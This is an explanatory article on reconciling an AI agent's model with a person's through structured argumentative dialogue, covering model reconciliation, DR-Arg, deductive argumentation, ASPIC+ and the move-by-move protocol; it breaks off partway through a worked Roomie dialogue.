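# Reconciling an AI agent's model with a person's model through structured argument

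## Why an agent and a person would reconcile their models by arguing

Model reconciliation is a method for explaining an AI agent's decisions to the people who deal with it. The agent and the person each have a model of the task, which covers the current state, what each action requires and causes, and the goal. These models often differ, so a decision that follows from the agent's model may not make sense in the person's. The agent explains the decision by getting the person to change their model until the decision makes sense there too. Most methods compute the changes in advance and present them all at once. Dialectical reconciliation spreads them over a conversation in which the person asks questions and raises objections, and the agent answers with arguments and counterarguments, until the person has no further questions or objections. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced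 the idea under that name in *DR-HAI*, and Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published the revised system, DR-Arg, in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*. They call the agent the explainer and the person the explainee, written R and E in formulas.

### A good plan that looks like a bad one

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the underlying problem with the example of a Fetch, a mobile robot that has to carry a block from one place to another. Its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know the robot would think tucking the arm is a waste of time, because in their model the robot can move without any preparation. In the robot's model, moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and the tuck action does both. A Fetch that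 skips these preparations can topple over.

An agent can sometimes avoid explaining itself by choosing the plan that the person expects, even if the result is worse. Planning researchers call such a plan explicable. The Fetch robot cannot do this because the three-step plan the person expects violates the preconditions for moving, so it has to change the person's model instead.

Chakraborti and colleagues formalize this using planning models. A planning model M consists of a domain (the facts that can hold, and the actions with their preconditions, effects and costs), an initial state and a goal. A plan π is optimal in M if it reaches the goal and no plan with a lower cost does. A model reconciliation problem consists of the agent's model M_R, the person's model M_E, and a plan π that is optimal in M_R. An explanation is a set of changes to M_E that narrows the gap in cost between π and the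 best plan in the person's model. The explanation is complete if it closes the gap, making π optimal in the person's model too. Every change must agree with M_R, so the agent cannot get its plan accepted by making claims that are false in its own model. Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, write an explanation as a pair (ε⁺, ε⁻), where ε⁺ contains what the person should add to their model and ε⁻ what they should remove.

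For the Fetch, the person's model needs only one addition, that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the person accepts this, the three-step plan fails in their model too, and the four-step plan is the shortest one that works. A set of changes like this, which the agent computes beforehand and gives all at once, is called a one-shot explanation.

Most differences between the two models have nothing to do with the plan, so the agent doesn't need to recite them all. In tests on BlocksWorld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues introduced ten differences between the models and found that the smallest complete explanation needed only two or three. But finding that explanation requires a search through possible models, and the search time grows quickly with the number of differences. On one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two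 hours with ten.

### The same problem in logic

Model reconciliation is not limited to planning. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, restate the problem for anything that can be written as logical formulas. A knowledge base (KB) is a finite set of formulas stating what a party believes about the task. It is consistent if some assignment of true and false to the basic statements makes all its formulas true. It entails a formula φ, written KB ⊨ φ, if φ is true under every assignment that makes all of KB's formulas true. Planning problems also fit this form. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), a knowledge base that encodes a planning problem entails a valid plan.

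The agent's knowledge base entails its decision φ, written KB_R ⊨ φ. The person's knowledge base, KB_E, may entail neither φ nor ¬φ, in which case the person is missing something. Or it may entail the negation, KB_E ⊨ ¬φ, which gives the person grounds to expect the opposite. In the second case, adding formulas until KB_E entails φ would make it inconsistent, and an inconsistent knowledge base entails every formula. Reconciliation then also requires removing some of what KB_E already contains.

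A household robot called Roomie, which Vasileiou and colleagues used in their user study, gives a small example. Roomie is offline although its owner has plugged in the network cable; what she doesn't know is that the licence for the wired connection has expired. Boiled down to four formulas, the case looks like this:

- KB_R = {expired, expired → offline}
- KB_E = {cable, cable → ¬offline}

With φ = offline, KB_R entails φ and KB_E entails ¬φ. A one-shot explanation adds both of Roomie's formulas and removes one of the owner's. Removing either "the cable is in" or "if the cable is in, Roomie is online" restores consistency, and both options change the same number of formulas. But the owner can see the cable and would find it ridiculous to remove the first. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, notes more generally that smallest explanations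 are not unique and that users attach different value to model updates that are equivalent in theory. An agent that computes its explanation alone has to guess which one the person will accept.

The algorithm in the hitting-set paper finds a smallest set of formulas to add to KB_E so that it entails φ. It takes the smallest candidate not yet ruled out and uses a satisfiability solver (a program that looks for an assignment that makes given formulas true) to check whether KB_E plus the candidate entails φ. If not, the algorithm identifies a group of formulas from KB_R, at least one of which must appear in any working explanation. The next candidate must include at least one formula from each group found so far, and the first candidate to pass the check is a smallest explanation. Vasileiou and colleagues report that this clearly outperforms the 2017 search when explanations are long or the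 models differ greatly. However, every check uses KB_E, so the agent must have the person's knowledge base before it begins.

### Two assumptions that a dialogue can drop

Research on model reconciliation began by assuming that the agent already knows the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the robot has no direct access to the human's model and would have to learn it, but they take the model as given so that they can study explanations. Later authors have questioned this assumption. Dung and Son point out that a person may revise their model without the robot noticing. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, a 2026 paper on robots that help people with daily tasks, calls the assumption unrealistic in that setting because spelling out an entire mental model is too much trouble for the user. It offers an alternative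 to conversation, in which a language model uses the user's question and the robot's own data to predict how the two models differ.

The other assumption, that one explanation is enough, fails in the Fetch example. Suppose the person has accepted that moving requires a tucked arm, and later learns that it also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so in their model the robot now needs a separate crouch action. The plan that made sense to them after the explanation now looks wrong again, even though what they learned is true.

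Chakraborti and colleagues' remedy within the one-shot approach is to tell the person from the outset that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. No further correction towards the robot's model can then upset the plan. They call explanations with this property monotonic, but finding the smallest ones is slow. On three of their four problems in the Rover domain, another planning benchmark, the search took about 2,000 seconds, against roughly 100 for a smallest explanation without the guarantee. The search also still requires the agent to have the person's model.

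In a dialogue, the agent doesn't need a full copy of the person's model, because the person's objections reveal the parts that matter. DR-Arg therefore gives neither party advance access to the other's knowledge base. For example, a robot explains that it tucks its arm because moving requires it. If the person objects that moving also requires a lowered torso, the robot answers that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

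This shifts some of the work to the person, who must notice that something is wrong and say what it is, which people can't always do. The assistive-robotics paper notes that a user may not know that an object or action is unknown to the robot. Such a user has no objection to raise. A system that predicts the gap could in principle mention it unprompted.

### Understanding without agreement

Conversations have different purposes, and the rules that suit one may ruin another. Much work on formal dialogue builds on a table that the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995 and that Walton and Macagno (2007) reproduce in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*. The table classifies dialogues by their starting situation and the parties' shared goal. In persuasion, the parties hold conflicting views, and each tries to win the other over by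 argument. In information-seeking, one party lacks information that the other is in a position to have, as when a tourist asks a shopkeeper the way to the station. In inquiry, nobody has the answer, and the parties work together to find a proof or show that there can't be one. The other types are negotiation, deliberation and eristic dialogue, which is roughly quarrelling.

Vasileiou and colleagues present dialectical reconciliation as a further type of dialogue. It combines the clash of views found in persuasion with the asymmetry of information-seeking, where one party knows and the other asks. The closest match in the older scheme is probably didactic dialogue, a subtype of information-seeking that aims to turn a layman into an expert. The goal of dialectical reconciliation is for the explainee to understand, from the explainer's perspective, why the explainer decided as it did, even if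 the explainee still thinks the decision was wrong.

This is possible because KB_E has an unusual meaning in DR-Arg. It contains what the person thinks the agent knows, which may be nothing, rather than what the person believes about the world. When KB_E comes to entail φ, this means only that the person can derive the decision from their picture of the agent. Suppose Roomie's owner renewed the licence yesterday. She can be sure that Roomie's records are out of date and still understand why a robot with those records stays offline.

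Dialectical reconciliation and persuasion have similar formal definitions. In Vasileiou and colleagues' 2023 logical comparison, a persuasion dialogue begins with one party's knowledge base entailing φ and the other's entailing ¬φ, and it aims for the second party's knowledge base to entail φ. Dialectical reconciliation can begin from the same conditions and has the same formal goal. The two differ in what KB_E represents and in which moves the rules permit.

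A constructed example shows how much the moves matter by running one small disagreement under three sets of rules. Under the persuasion rules, the explainee states a reason against the decision, the parties get stuck on one of its premises, and the explainer gives up. Under the information-seeking rules, the explainee asks for grounds, accepts them one at a time, and never gets to say why they expected the opposite. Under the DR-Arg rules, the explainee raises the objection and the explainer replies to it. Because this is a single example in which the parties follow fixed policies for what to assert and accept, it is good evidence that the rules differ, but it provides no evidence that people learn more from one set than from another.

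The reading of KB_E also has a drawback. DR-Arg revises only the explainee's knowledge base, so if Roomie's licence records are wrong, they stay wrong after a successful dialogue. The 2017 paper had allowed for a more two-sided exchange, in which a person who doesn't accept an explanation might negotiate in further dialogue, for instance to have the robot's model updated.

Vasileiou and colleagues draw on psychology to support the claim that arguing helps people understand. They suggest that an explainee who takes an active part and has to rebuild the explanation in their own head should learn more, and they cite Philip Johnson-Laird's work on mental models and *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011). The second citation is a weaker fit than it appears, because Mercier and Sperber hypothesize that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments intended to persuade,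 and dialectical reconciliation explicitly does not aim to persuade. If they are right, people have an aptitude for weighing others' arguments, which DR-Arg can use, but it doesn't follow that this aptitude also helps them understand a position they don't share. The psychologist Jonathan Evans's reply, *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), is closer to what DR-Arg needs. Evans accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that it then came to support reflective thinking and decisions with real consequences.

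### From plans to arguments, 2017 to 2024

Before 2017, most work on explaining plans had the planner justify its decision in terms of its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues called this a "soliloquy", useful to hardly anyone except an expert debugging the system. In their conclusion, they suggested as a next step that an agent unsure of the person's model might consider several candidate models and refine them through dialogue.

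The approach first moved into logic in 2019, when Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son published a preliminary framework. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* generalised it in 2020, with an update that removes formulas from the person's knowledge base if they would contradict the explanation. The hitting-set algorithm appeared the same year, and a 2022 extension covered domains that mix discrete and continuous quantities. All of these compute an explanation from two knowledge bases that the agent can read. Dung and Son dropped the assumption that the agent can read the person's knowledge base in 2022. In their dialogues about plans, the robot doesn't know the human's model.

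DR-HAI, which Son co-authored, followed in 2023 and combined the logic-based line with formal argumentation, so that each party can present its reasons as arguments and attack the other's. Dialogues in DR-HAI closed with a move named "agree-to-disagree". DR-Arg, which appeared at the KR conference in 2024, calls this move "understand". *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, a 2025 follow-up, gives the person's model a different role, with the agent estimating it from the arguments that the person puts forward.

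## How arguments and counterarguments are built

DR-Arg builds its arguments with deductive argumentation, a theory from Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter in which every argument is a small proof in classical logic. Every objection the explainee raises therefore depends on premises that cannot all be true together. ASPIC+, a well-known alternative, also has rules with exceptions, so she can also accept all the premises and dispute the step from them to the conclusion.

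### Arguments as small proofs

An argument in the deductive theory is a pair ⟨Γ, φ⟩, where Γ is a set of premises and φ is the claim. Vasileiou and colleagues set four conditions for ⟨Γ, φ⟩ to count as an argument for φ from a knowledge base KB:

- Γ ⊆ KB, so all the premises come from the knowledge base.
- Γ ⊨ φ, so the claim is true whenever the premises are.
- Γ ⊭ ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so the premises are consistent.
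- No proper subset of Γ entails φ, so the claim needs every premise.

For Roomie, the robot whose licence has expired, the argument for being offline is ⟨{expired, expired → offline}, offline⟩. Without the consistency condition, a robot with two contradictory records could argue for any claim. The last condition, minimality, excludes irrelevant premises. If Roomie's battery is also low, adding that fact to the premises leaves the proof valid, but the result no longer counts as an argument.

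Two arguments are counterarguments to each other if their combined premises are inconsistent, written Γ₁ ∪ Γ₂ ⊨ ⊥. Roomie's owner has the argument ⟨{cable, cable → ¬offline}, ¬offline⟩. Each argument's premises are consistent on their own, but the four premises together entail both offline and ¬offline. The definition also covers an attack on a single premise. If she answers with ⟨{renewed, renewed → ¬expired}, ¬expired⟩, she contradicts one of Roomie's premises but not Roomie's claim.

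DR-Arg's definition of a counterargument is very broad. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, argue that only an argument's final conclusion should decide what it attacks. Suppose someone argues that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. A good reply is that Tweety is a penguin and penguins don't fly. Adding the premise "animals that don't fly have no wings" extends this reply to the conclusion that Tweety has no wings, but nobody would offer that as an objection to the claim that Tweety flies. DR-Arg counts the extended reply as a counterargument too, because its premises still clash with the original ones. In classical logic there are infinitely many such extensions. DR-Arg limits the problem in practice by choosing the argument with the fewest premises, so the short reply comes first.

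### Finding arguments with a satisfiability solver

Vasileiou and colleagues compute arguments with a method from *MUS-based generation of arguments and counter-arguments* (Besnard, Grégoire and colleagues, 2010), which relies on proof by contradiction. A minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS, is a set of formulas that cannot all be true together but can be if any one is removed. To find an argument for φ, the program adds ¬φ to the knowledge base and looks for a MUS that contains ¬φ. The other formulas in that MUS are the premises Γ.

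All four conditions then hold. Γ comes from the knowledge base, and because Γ and ¬φ can't be true together, Γ entails φ. Removing any formula from a MUS makes the rest satisfiable. Removing ¬φ leaves Γ, so Γ is consistent. Removing any other formula leaves ¬φ and a smaller part of Γ, so no smaller part of Γ entails φ. In Roomie's case, adding ¬offline to KB_R gives {expired, expired → offline, ¬offline}. This whole set is a MUS, and removing ¬offline leaves the two premises of Roomie's argument.

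The same search finds objections. To attack a premise γ, a party needs an argument for ¬γ, so the program adds γ to that party's knowledge base and looks for a MUS containing it. DR-Arg also lets each party borrow premises that the other has already stated. The combined pool may be inconsistent even before the program adds γ, so the program must ignore any MUS that lacks γ.

The simplest way to find a MUS is to start from an unsatisfiable set and try removing each formula in turn, leaving it out if the remainder is still unsatisfiable. Each step takes one call to a satisfiability solver. The result is minimal but not necessarily the smallest MUS, which is harder to find.

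In the worst case, all of this takes a lot of computation. van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil (2025), in *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*, note that deciding whether premises entail a claim is NP-hard in propositional logic, so no known algorithm is fast on every input. They place the minimality check in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists believe contains even harder problems. In first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some" objects, entailment is undecidable. Typical cases can be much easier. In Vasileiou and colleagues' tests on randomly generated knowledge bases, computing the arguments for a dialogue took at most 0.05 seconds at the smallest size, 200, and 12 to 14 minutes at the largest, 800,000.

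Van Berkel and colleagues also question whether arguments should have to pass the consistency and minimality checks at all. People in a real debate don't check every argument for superfluous premises, and they usually point out an inconsistency to the speaker. Their alternative, Dialectical Cl-Arg, drops both checks and divides an argument's premises into those the speaker is committed to and those the speaker supposes only because the other party holds them. For example, a university's budget rules out attending both conference A and conference B. A critic who is committed only to the budget can suppose the other party's plan to attend B and conclude that attending A is ruled out. Opponents may attack only the critic's own commitments, so the critic doesn't have to defend the plan to attend B. DR-Arg also lets a party borrow premises, but its arguments don't mark which ones the speaker believes.

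### Rules that allow exceptions

ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying argumentation systems in which the designer chooses the logical language and the rules. Each rule is either strict or defeasible. Someone who accepts everything on the left of a strict rule, φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, must accept ψ no matter what. If the rule is defeasible, written φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ, they must accept ψ unless they have a good reason not to. The strict arrow marks a rule for drawing inferences, whereas the arrow in DR-Arg's formulas is the "if … then" of classical logic and appears within a party's beliefs.

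The knowledge base also has two parts: axioms, which are certain and cannot be attacked, and ordinary premises, which are open to challenge. An argument is a tree built by applying rules to items in the knowledge base, then applying further rules to the results. Each intermediate result, together with the steps leading to it, is a sub-argument.

One argument can attack another in three ways:

- It undermines the other if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's ordinary premises.
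- It rebuts the other if its conclusion contradicts the result of a defeasible rule that the other uses.
- It undercuts the other if it concludes that one of the other's defeasible rules does not apply in this case.

Every defeasible rule has a name, a formula stating that the rule applies, which makes undercutting possible. Modgil and Prakken illustrate this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, so presumably it is red. Then someone points out that a red light is shining on it. This takes away the reason for thinking the object is red, without giving any reason to think it is some other colour.

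In ASPIC+, a successful attack is a defeat. Whether an undermining or rebutting attack succeeds usually depends on a preference ordering over arguments. If A undermines or rebuts B at a sub-argument B′, A defeats B unless A is strictly weaker than B′. In the Tweety example, a preference for more specific information lets the penguin argument defeat the bird argument. Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of preferences, because an undercutter is a reason not to use a rule, and a preference for using that rule would contradict it.

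The ordering over arguments can come from orderings over their rules and premises. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules that each argument uses, or their ordinary premises if neither argument uses defeasible rules. The weakest-link principle compares all of the arguments' defeasible rules and ordinary premises. If both arguments contain both kinds of element, one ranks lower only if its rules and its premises are both weaker. Modgil and Prakken allow two ways of comparing these sets. Under the elitist comparison, a set is weaker if one of its members is weaker than every member of the other set. Under the democratic comparison, each of its members must be weaker than some member of the other set.

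### Deciding which arguments stand

After determining which arguments defeat which, ASPIC+ evaluates them using Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of abstract argumentation. This is not the Dung of Dung and Son. The theory treats arguments as points and attacks as arrows between them, and defines which sets of arguments a reasoner can accept together. A set is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. A set defends an argument if its members attack all of that argument's attackers. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that contains every argument it defends is complete. In ASPIC+, Modgil and Prakken apply the conflict-free test to all attacks, but count only defeats to determine what a set defends.

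The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. With finitely many arguments, one can build it by starting with the arguments that nothing defeats, adding every argument they defend, and repeating this until there is nothing left to add. A preferred extension is a complete set that is not contained in any larger complete set, and there may be several.

In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. If the two rules are equally strong, the argument that he was a pacifist and the argument that he wasn't defeat each other. There are two preferred extensions, one containing each argument. The grounded extension contains neither, so a cautious reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism. An argument is credulously justified under a semantics if at least one extension contains it, and sceptically justified if all of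 them do.

### When the results are rational

Even with sensible definitions, an argumentation system can endorse contradictory conclusions. Researchers therefore test systems against rationality postulates, which are conditions that any acceptable set of arguments should meet. Modgil and Prakken prove four of them for ASPIC+:

- Sub-argument closure: accepting an argument means accepting all its sub-arguments.
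- Closure under strict rules: whatever follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules is also an accepted conclusion.
- Direct consistency: no two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

The proofs cover every complete extension, including the grounded and preferred ones, but they depend on how the designer sets up the system. The strict rules alone must not derive a contradiction from the axioms. They must also allow the negation of a rule's conclusion, together with all but one of its premises, to imply the negation of the remaining premise. Modgil and Prakken call this property closure under transposition (or contraposition, a closely related condition).

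Suppose a light suggests that a robot is in its dock, a noise suggests that it is cleaning, and a strict rule states that a docked robot is not cleaning. The light argument leads to the conclusion that the robot is not cleaning, which rebuts the noise argument. The noise argument can't rebut it in return, because ASPIC+ does not allow rebuttals of a strict rule's conclusion. If the noise is also the better evidence under the last-link principle, the light argument's attack fails, and both arguments stay undefeated even though they contradict each other. Adding the reversed rule, that a cleaning robot is not docked, extends the noise argument to the conclusion "not docked", which defeats the light argument at its defeasible step.

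The proofs also require a reasonable preference ordering. An argument built only from axioms and strict rules must outrank every argument with a fallible part, and adding further axioms and strict steps to a single argument must not change its strength. Finally, in any finite group of arguments, at least one must not be stronger than the strict combination of all the others. The last-link and weakest-link orderings meet these requirements with either way of comparing sets.

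Van Berkel and colleagues describe a further postulate, non-contamination, which requires that adding completely unrelated information should not remove a conclusion. ASPIC+ can violate it. Suppose the strict rules include all of classical logic, and the two arguments about Nixon are added to a knowledge base about the weather. Together they yield a contradiction, from which classical logic can derive anything, including "it will not rain". The resulting argument attacks an ordinary forecast of rain. Under grounded semantics, neither Nixon argument is accepted, so no accepted argument defends the forecast and the system stops predicting rain. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) replaces the restriction on rebuttals with a more general form of rebuttal and satisfies five postulates under a version of preferred semantics. It presents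 its framework as the first in the ASPIC style to satisfy all five with both rebuttals and undercuts.

Classical argumentation is a special case of ASPIC+ that has no defeasible rules, takes every valid classical inference as a strict rule, treats all formulas as ordinary premises, and requires each argument's premises to be consistent. The only way to attack an argument is therefore to undermine it, which means attacking one of its premises. Without preferences, the preferred extensions correspond to the maximal consistent subsets of the knowledge base, so argumentation alone can't determine which side of a conflict is right.

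DR-Arg uses classical arguments but defines counterarguments differently, and combining its definition with Dung's semantics would break indirect consistency. For example, suppose three arguments each have a single premise that is also the claim: expired, expired → offline, and ¬offline. Any two of these premises are consistent, so none of the arguments is a counterargument to another. Counterarguments are always mutual, so the set also defends itself against any attacker, but its three conclusions are inconsistent together. DR-Arg avoids this problem because it never computes extensions. It uses counterarguments only to decide which replies are possible, and restores consistency later, when it updates the explainee's knowledge base.

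### The outdated app

In Vasileiou and colleagues' scenario, Roomie's owner also has an outdated phone app that shows "connected" although the robot is offline. The two encodings below are for comparison and are not from their paper.

In ASPIC+, let the ordinary premises be shows (the app shows "connected"), outdated and expired. There are three defeasible rules and no strict ones:

- d₁: shows ⇒ connected
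- d₂: outdated ⇒ ¬d₁
- d₃: expired ⇒ ¬connected

The owner uses d₁ to argue that Roomie is connected, and Roomie uses d₃ to argue that it isn't. If the rules are equally strong, each argument defeats the other. If we ignore d₂, there are then two preferred extensions, one for each side, and the grounded extension contains only premises.

Roomie then uses d₂ to argue that the app's display is not evidence of a connection because the app is outdated. This undercuts the owner's argument, and nothing attacks the undercutter. The grounded extension now contains the undercutter, which defends Roomie's argument about the licence, so ¬connected is justified. The owner can still accept everything she has seen, and even the rule that the app is normally right. If the licence had been valid, the undercutter would have left it undecided whether Roomie was connected.

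In the deductive version, the owner argues from {shows, shows → connected} and Roomie from {expired, expired → ¬connected}. The four formulas cannot all be true, so anyone who accepts Roomie's two premises must reject one of the owner's. The owner can see the display, so the sensible choice is to reject shows → connected. But then she can no longer infer a connection from the display, even after she has updated the app.

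The app's being outdated plays no part in this exchange. The formula outdated is consistent with the owner's premises, so an argument that merely states it is not a counterargument. Repairing this by giving Roomie the formula outdated → ¬(shows → connected) would let it prove too much. In classical logic, ¬(shows → connected) is equivalent to shows ∧ ¬connected, so Roomie could prove that it was offline just because the app was old, when the aim was only to establish that the app is unreliable.

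A better repair is to write the exception into the rule, as shows ∧ ¬outdated → connected. The owner then also needs the premise ¬outdated, which Roomie can attack without claiming anything about the connection. Whoever writes the rule has to think of the exception beforehand, and the owner needs a premise ruling out each exception in the rule before she can conclude anything from the display.

Assumption-based argumentation, or ABA, makes such hidden premises explicit. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) defines an ABA framework as a language, a set of inference rules, a set of assumptions, and at least one contrary for each assumption. An argument uses the rules to derive its claim from assumptions, and it attacks another argument if its claim is a contrary of one of the other's assumptions. For Roomie, a rule could derive *connected*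 from *shows* and the assumption *current*, whose contrary is *outdated*. The fact that the app is outdated then attacks the owner's argument directly. Modgil and Prakken treat ABA as the special case of ASPIC+ in which arguments use only strict rules and assumptions and all have equal strength. ABA therefore needs similar care to guarantee consistency, since its definition allows two rules to state p and ¬p as facts. Fan and Toni use ABA for dialogues in which two agents pool rules, assumptions and contraries, and they prove that certain successful dialogues establish acceptable claims.

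### Why the contents of an argument matter

According to Vasileiou and colleagues, most earlier work on explanation through argumentation used abstract frameworks, which record which arguments attack which others but not what the arguments contain. They chose structured arguments because participants in an explanatory dialogue need to present the contents of arguments and build new arguments from those contents. If Roomie argues from expired, its owner can ask why the licence has expired or object that she renewed it. An abstract framework could record that her objection attacks Roomie's argument, but someone would have to work out both arguments and the attack beforehand. Fan and Toni give a similar reason for basing their dialogues on ABA, which lets the agents construct arguments together during the conversation.

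The contents of arguments can also affect which ones win. Modgil and Prakken discuss a case in which an expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, while a three-year-old insists that it isn't a Stradivarius. In an abstract framework, the child's argument attacks the expert's, but not the other way round, since "expensive" does not contradict the child's claim. The child's attack fails because the expert is more reliable, so neither argument is defeated and the framework accepts both. When the expert's argument is broken into its parts, the sub-argument that the violin is a Stradivarius contradicts the child's claim and defeats the child's argument.

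### What deductive propositional logic leaves out

Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that propositional logic and deductive arguments may not be enough for complex real-world domains. Propositional logic can't express a general statement about all objects of a kind. If every outdated app is unreliable, the knowledge base needs a separate formula for each app. It also can't express degrees of belief, so Roomie can't represent a 70 per cent chance that the licence server has made a mistake. They suggest assumption-based argumentation (ABA) and probabilistic argumentation as possible remedies.

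Rules with exceptions are the more contested case. Supporters of deductive argumentation see argument as a way to handle inconsistent information, and they value the deductive approach because classical logic is well understood. Modgil and Prakken reply that people often make reasonable but fallible inferences from information that is entirely consistent. For example, it can be true that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, that Quakers are normally pacifists, and that Republicans normally aren't. Writing these generalisations as classical implications turns four true statements into a contradiction, so the reasoner must reject one. The outdated app example has the same problem, and it is an everyday misunderstanding that an explanatory dialogue would need to handle. Modgil and Prakken have the stronger case here, although a designer who knows the likely exceptions can write them into the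 premises.

ASPIC+ therefore seems a natural basis for dialectical reconciliation, but explanation dialogues built directly on it appear to be rare, if any exist. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) describes a dialogue system with ASPIC+ arguments, but the system is for persuasion. It handles enthymemes, which are arguments with some premises left unstated, and its example comes from the American court case *Frazier v. Cupp*. Fan and Toni point out that their ABA dialogues are also ASPIC+ dialogues, since ASPIC+ generalises ABA, but their model is not specific to explanation. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) presents an explanation dialogue in which a user can question a planner's arguments for its plan. Those arguments follow argument schemes, which are standard patterns of reasoning with critical questions attached. ASPIC+ can express such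 schemes as defeasible rules, so a version of that dialogue in ASPIC+ looks feasible.

Moving DR-Arg to ASPIC+ would require a new definition of success. Currently, a dialogue succeeds when the explainee's updated knowledge base entails the decisions she asked about, and in classical logic adding premises never undoes an entailment. In ASPIC+, the natural counterpart would be that the decision is a justified conclusion, but a single new fact can make a conclusion no longer justified. For example, an owner who has accepted that Roomie is offline because its licence expired might then learn of a grace period for late renewals, which undercuts the inference from the expired licence and puts the conclusion back in doubt.

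## The dialogue protocol, move by move

DR-Arg treats an explanation as a game in which two parties take turns. This idea comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who in 1970 and 1971 described dialogues as games with rules for what a player may say and when. DR-Arg has four moves: query, support, refute and understand. Vasileiou and colleagues define each move by its preconditions and effect, much as a planning model defines a robot's actions. The preconditions depend on what the parties have said so far and what their knowledge bases contain. The effect is always a new entry in a public record.

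### Four moves and two public records

Each party has its own record, called a commitment store (CS_E or CS_R), which Vasileiou and colleagues compare to a chat log. Each entry contains a move and its argument, if it has one. Both parties can read both stores, but neither can read the other's knowledge base. No move lets a party retract a statement, so a store shows everything the party has said, including things it may no longer believe.

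After the opening move, these rules apply, with γ standing for the formula that a move is about:

| Move | Who may make it | Preconditions | New entry in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| query(γ) | Explainee | γ is a premise of an argument the explainer has given; she has not queried γ before; KB_E ⊭ γ or KB_E ⊨ ¬γ | ⟨query(γ), ∅⟩ |
| support(γ) | Explainer | The explainee queried γ in the previous move; KB_R contains an argument A for γ that the explainer has not given before | ⟨support(γ), A⟩ |
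| refute(γ) | Either | γ is a premise or the claim of an argument the other party has given; the speaker has a counterargument A to γ that it has not given before | ⟨refute(γ), A⟩ |
| understand | Either | The speaker can make no other move | ⟨understand, ∅⟩ |

The explainee uses a query to ask for the grounds of a premise the explainer has used. Because of the last precondition, she asks only about things she doesn't already expect the explainer to hold. The precondition's second half is redundant if KB_E is consistent, since a consistent knowledge base that entails ¬γ cannot also entail γ. Vasileiou and colleagues give a stricter condition in the text around their 2024 table, that KB_E entails neither γ nor ¬γ. The two versions differ when the explainee expects the explainer to deny γ. She can object to γ under either version, but she can later ask for its grounds only under the table's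 version.

The explainer must give support immediately after the question, and the explainee can't ask the same question twice, so an explainer that used its turn for something else could never support γ. The explainer can give only one supporting argument per question, even if KB_R contains several. It can never volunteer information, because support requires a question and refute requires an argument to attack.

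In a refutation, the explainee may combine KB_E with any premises in the explainer's commitment store, even ones she doesn't believe. The explainer may likewise combine KB_R with any premises in the explainee's commitment store. For example, if the explainer has stated a, the explainee can argue that a, together with something else she thinks the explainer knows, rules out another of the explainer's premises. Vasileiou and colleagues allow this because people in real conversations build on what the other person has said. Support is stricter, since the explainer has to answer a query from KB_R alone.

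The understand move works as a pass. The dialogue continues if the explainer passes, because the explainee may still have questions or objections, and it ends when the explainee passes.

### Who speaks when, and which argument comes first

The explainee always opens with a query about a decision that KB_R entails and KB_E does not. The parties then alternate, making one move per turn. The explainee therefore can't object to one premise and ask about another in the same turn, and the explainer can't follow an answer with a second argument before she has replied.

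The protocol determines which moves are available, and a strategy chooses among them. Vasileiou and colleagues mention that strategies could use preferences or probabilities, but for simplicity they give each party an ordered list and have it make the first move on the list that is available:

- Explainee: refute, query, understand
- Explainer: support, refute, understand

A party can say "understand" only when it has no other move available, so the protocol already implies that "understand" comes last in both lists. The lists add that the explainee objects before she asks a question, and that the explainer answers a question before it objects to anything. They don't determine which premise the explainee should ask about if several qualify.

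When a party has several arguments available, it uses the one with the lowest cost. The framework does not specify the cost function, so Vasileiou and colleagues count premises. Short arguments are usually easier to follow, but this rule has an awkward side effect in their example.

### Nine moves about a robot in its dock

The 2024 paper illustrates the protocol with these two knowledge bases and the starting topic c:

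- KB_R = {a, b, a∧b→c, d, d→¬e, f, f→d}
- KB_E = {e, e→¬c, g, g∧a→¬f}

The paper gives the letters no meaning, but they fit a story about Roomie, the household robot. Roomie is staying in its dock tonight (c) because guests are staying over (a) and quiet mode is on (b). According to its records, it finished a cleaning round this afternoon (f), so the floor is clean (d) and no cleaning is due (¬e). Its owner assumes Roomie has cleaning due tonight (e), which would mean leaving the dock. She also assumes that it knows the sofa bed is out (g), and that with the sofa bed out and guests staying over, it can't have finished a round (g∧a→¬f).

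| Move | Party and move | Argument | In the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explainee, query(c) | None | The owner asks why Roomie is staying in its dock. |
| 2 | Explainer, support(c) | ⟨{a, b, a∧b→c}, c⟩ | Roomie cites the guests and quiet mode. |
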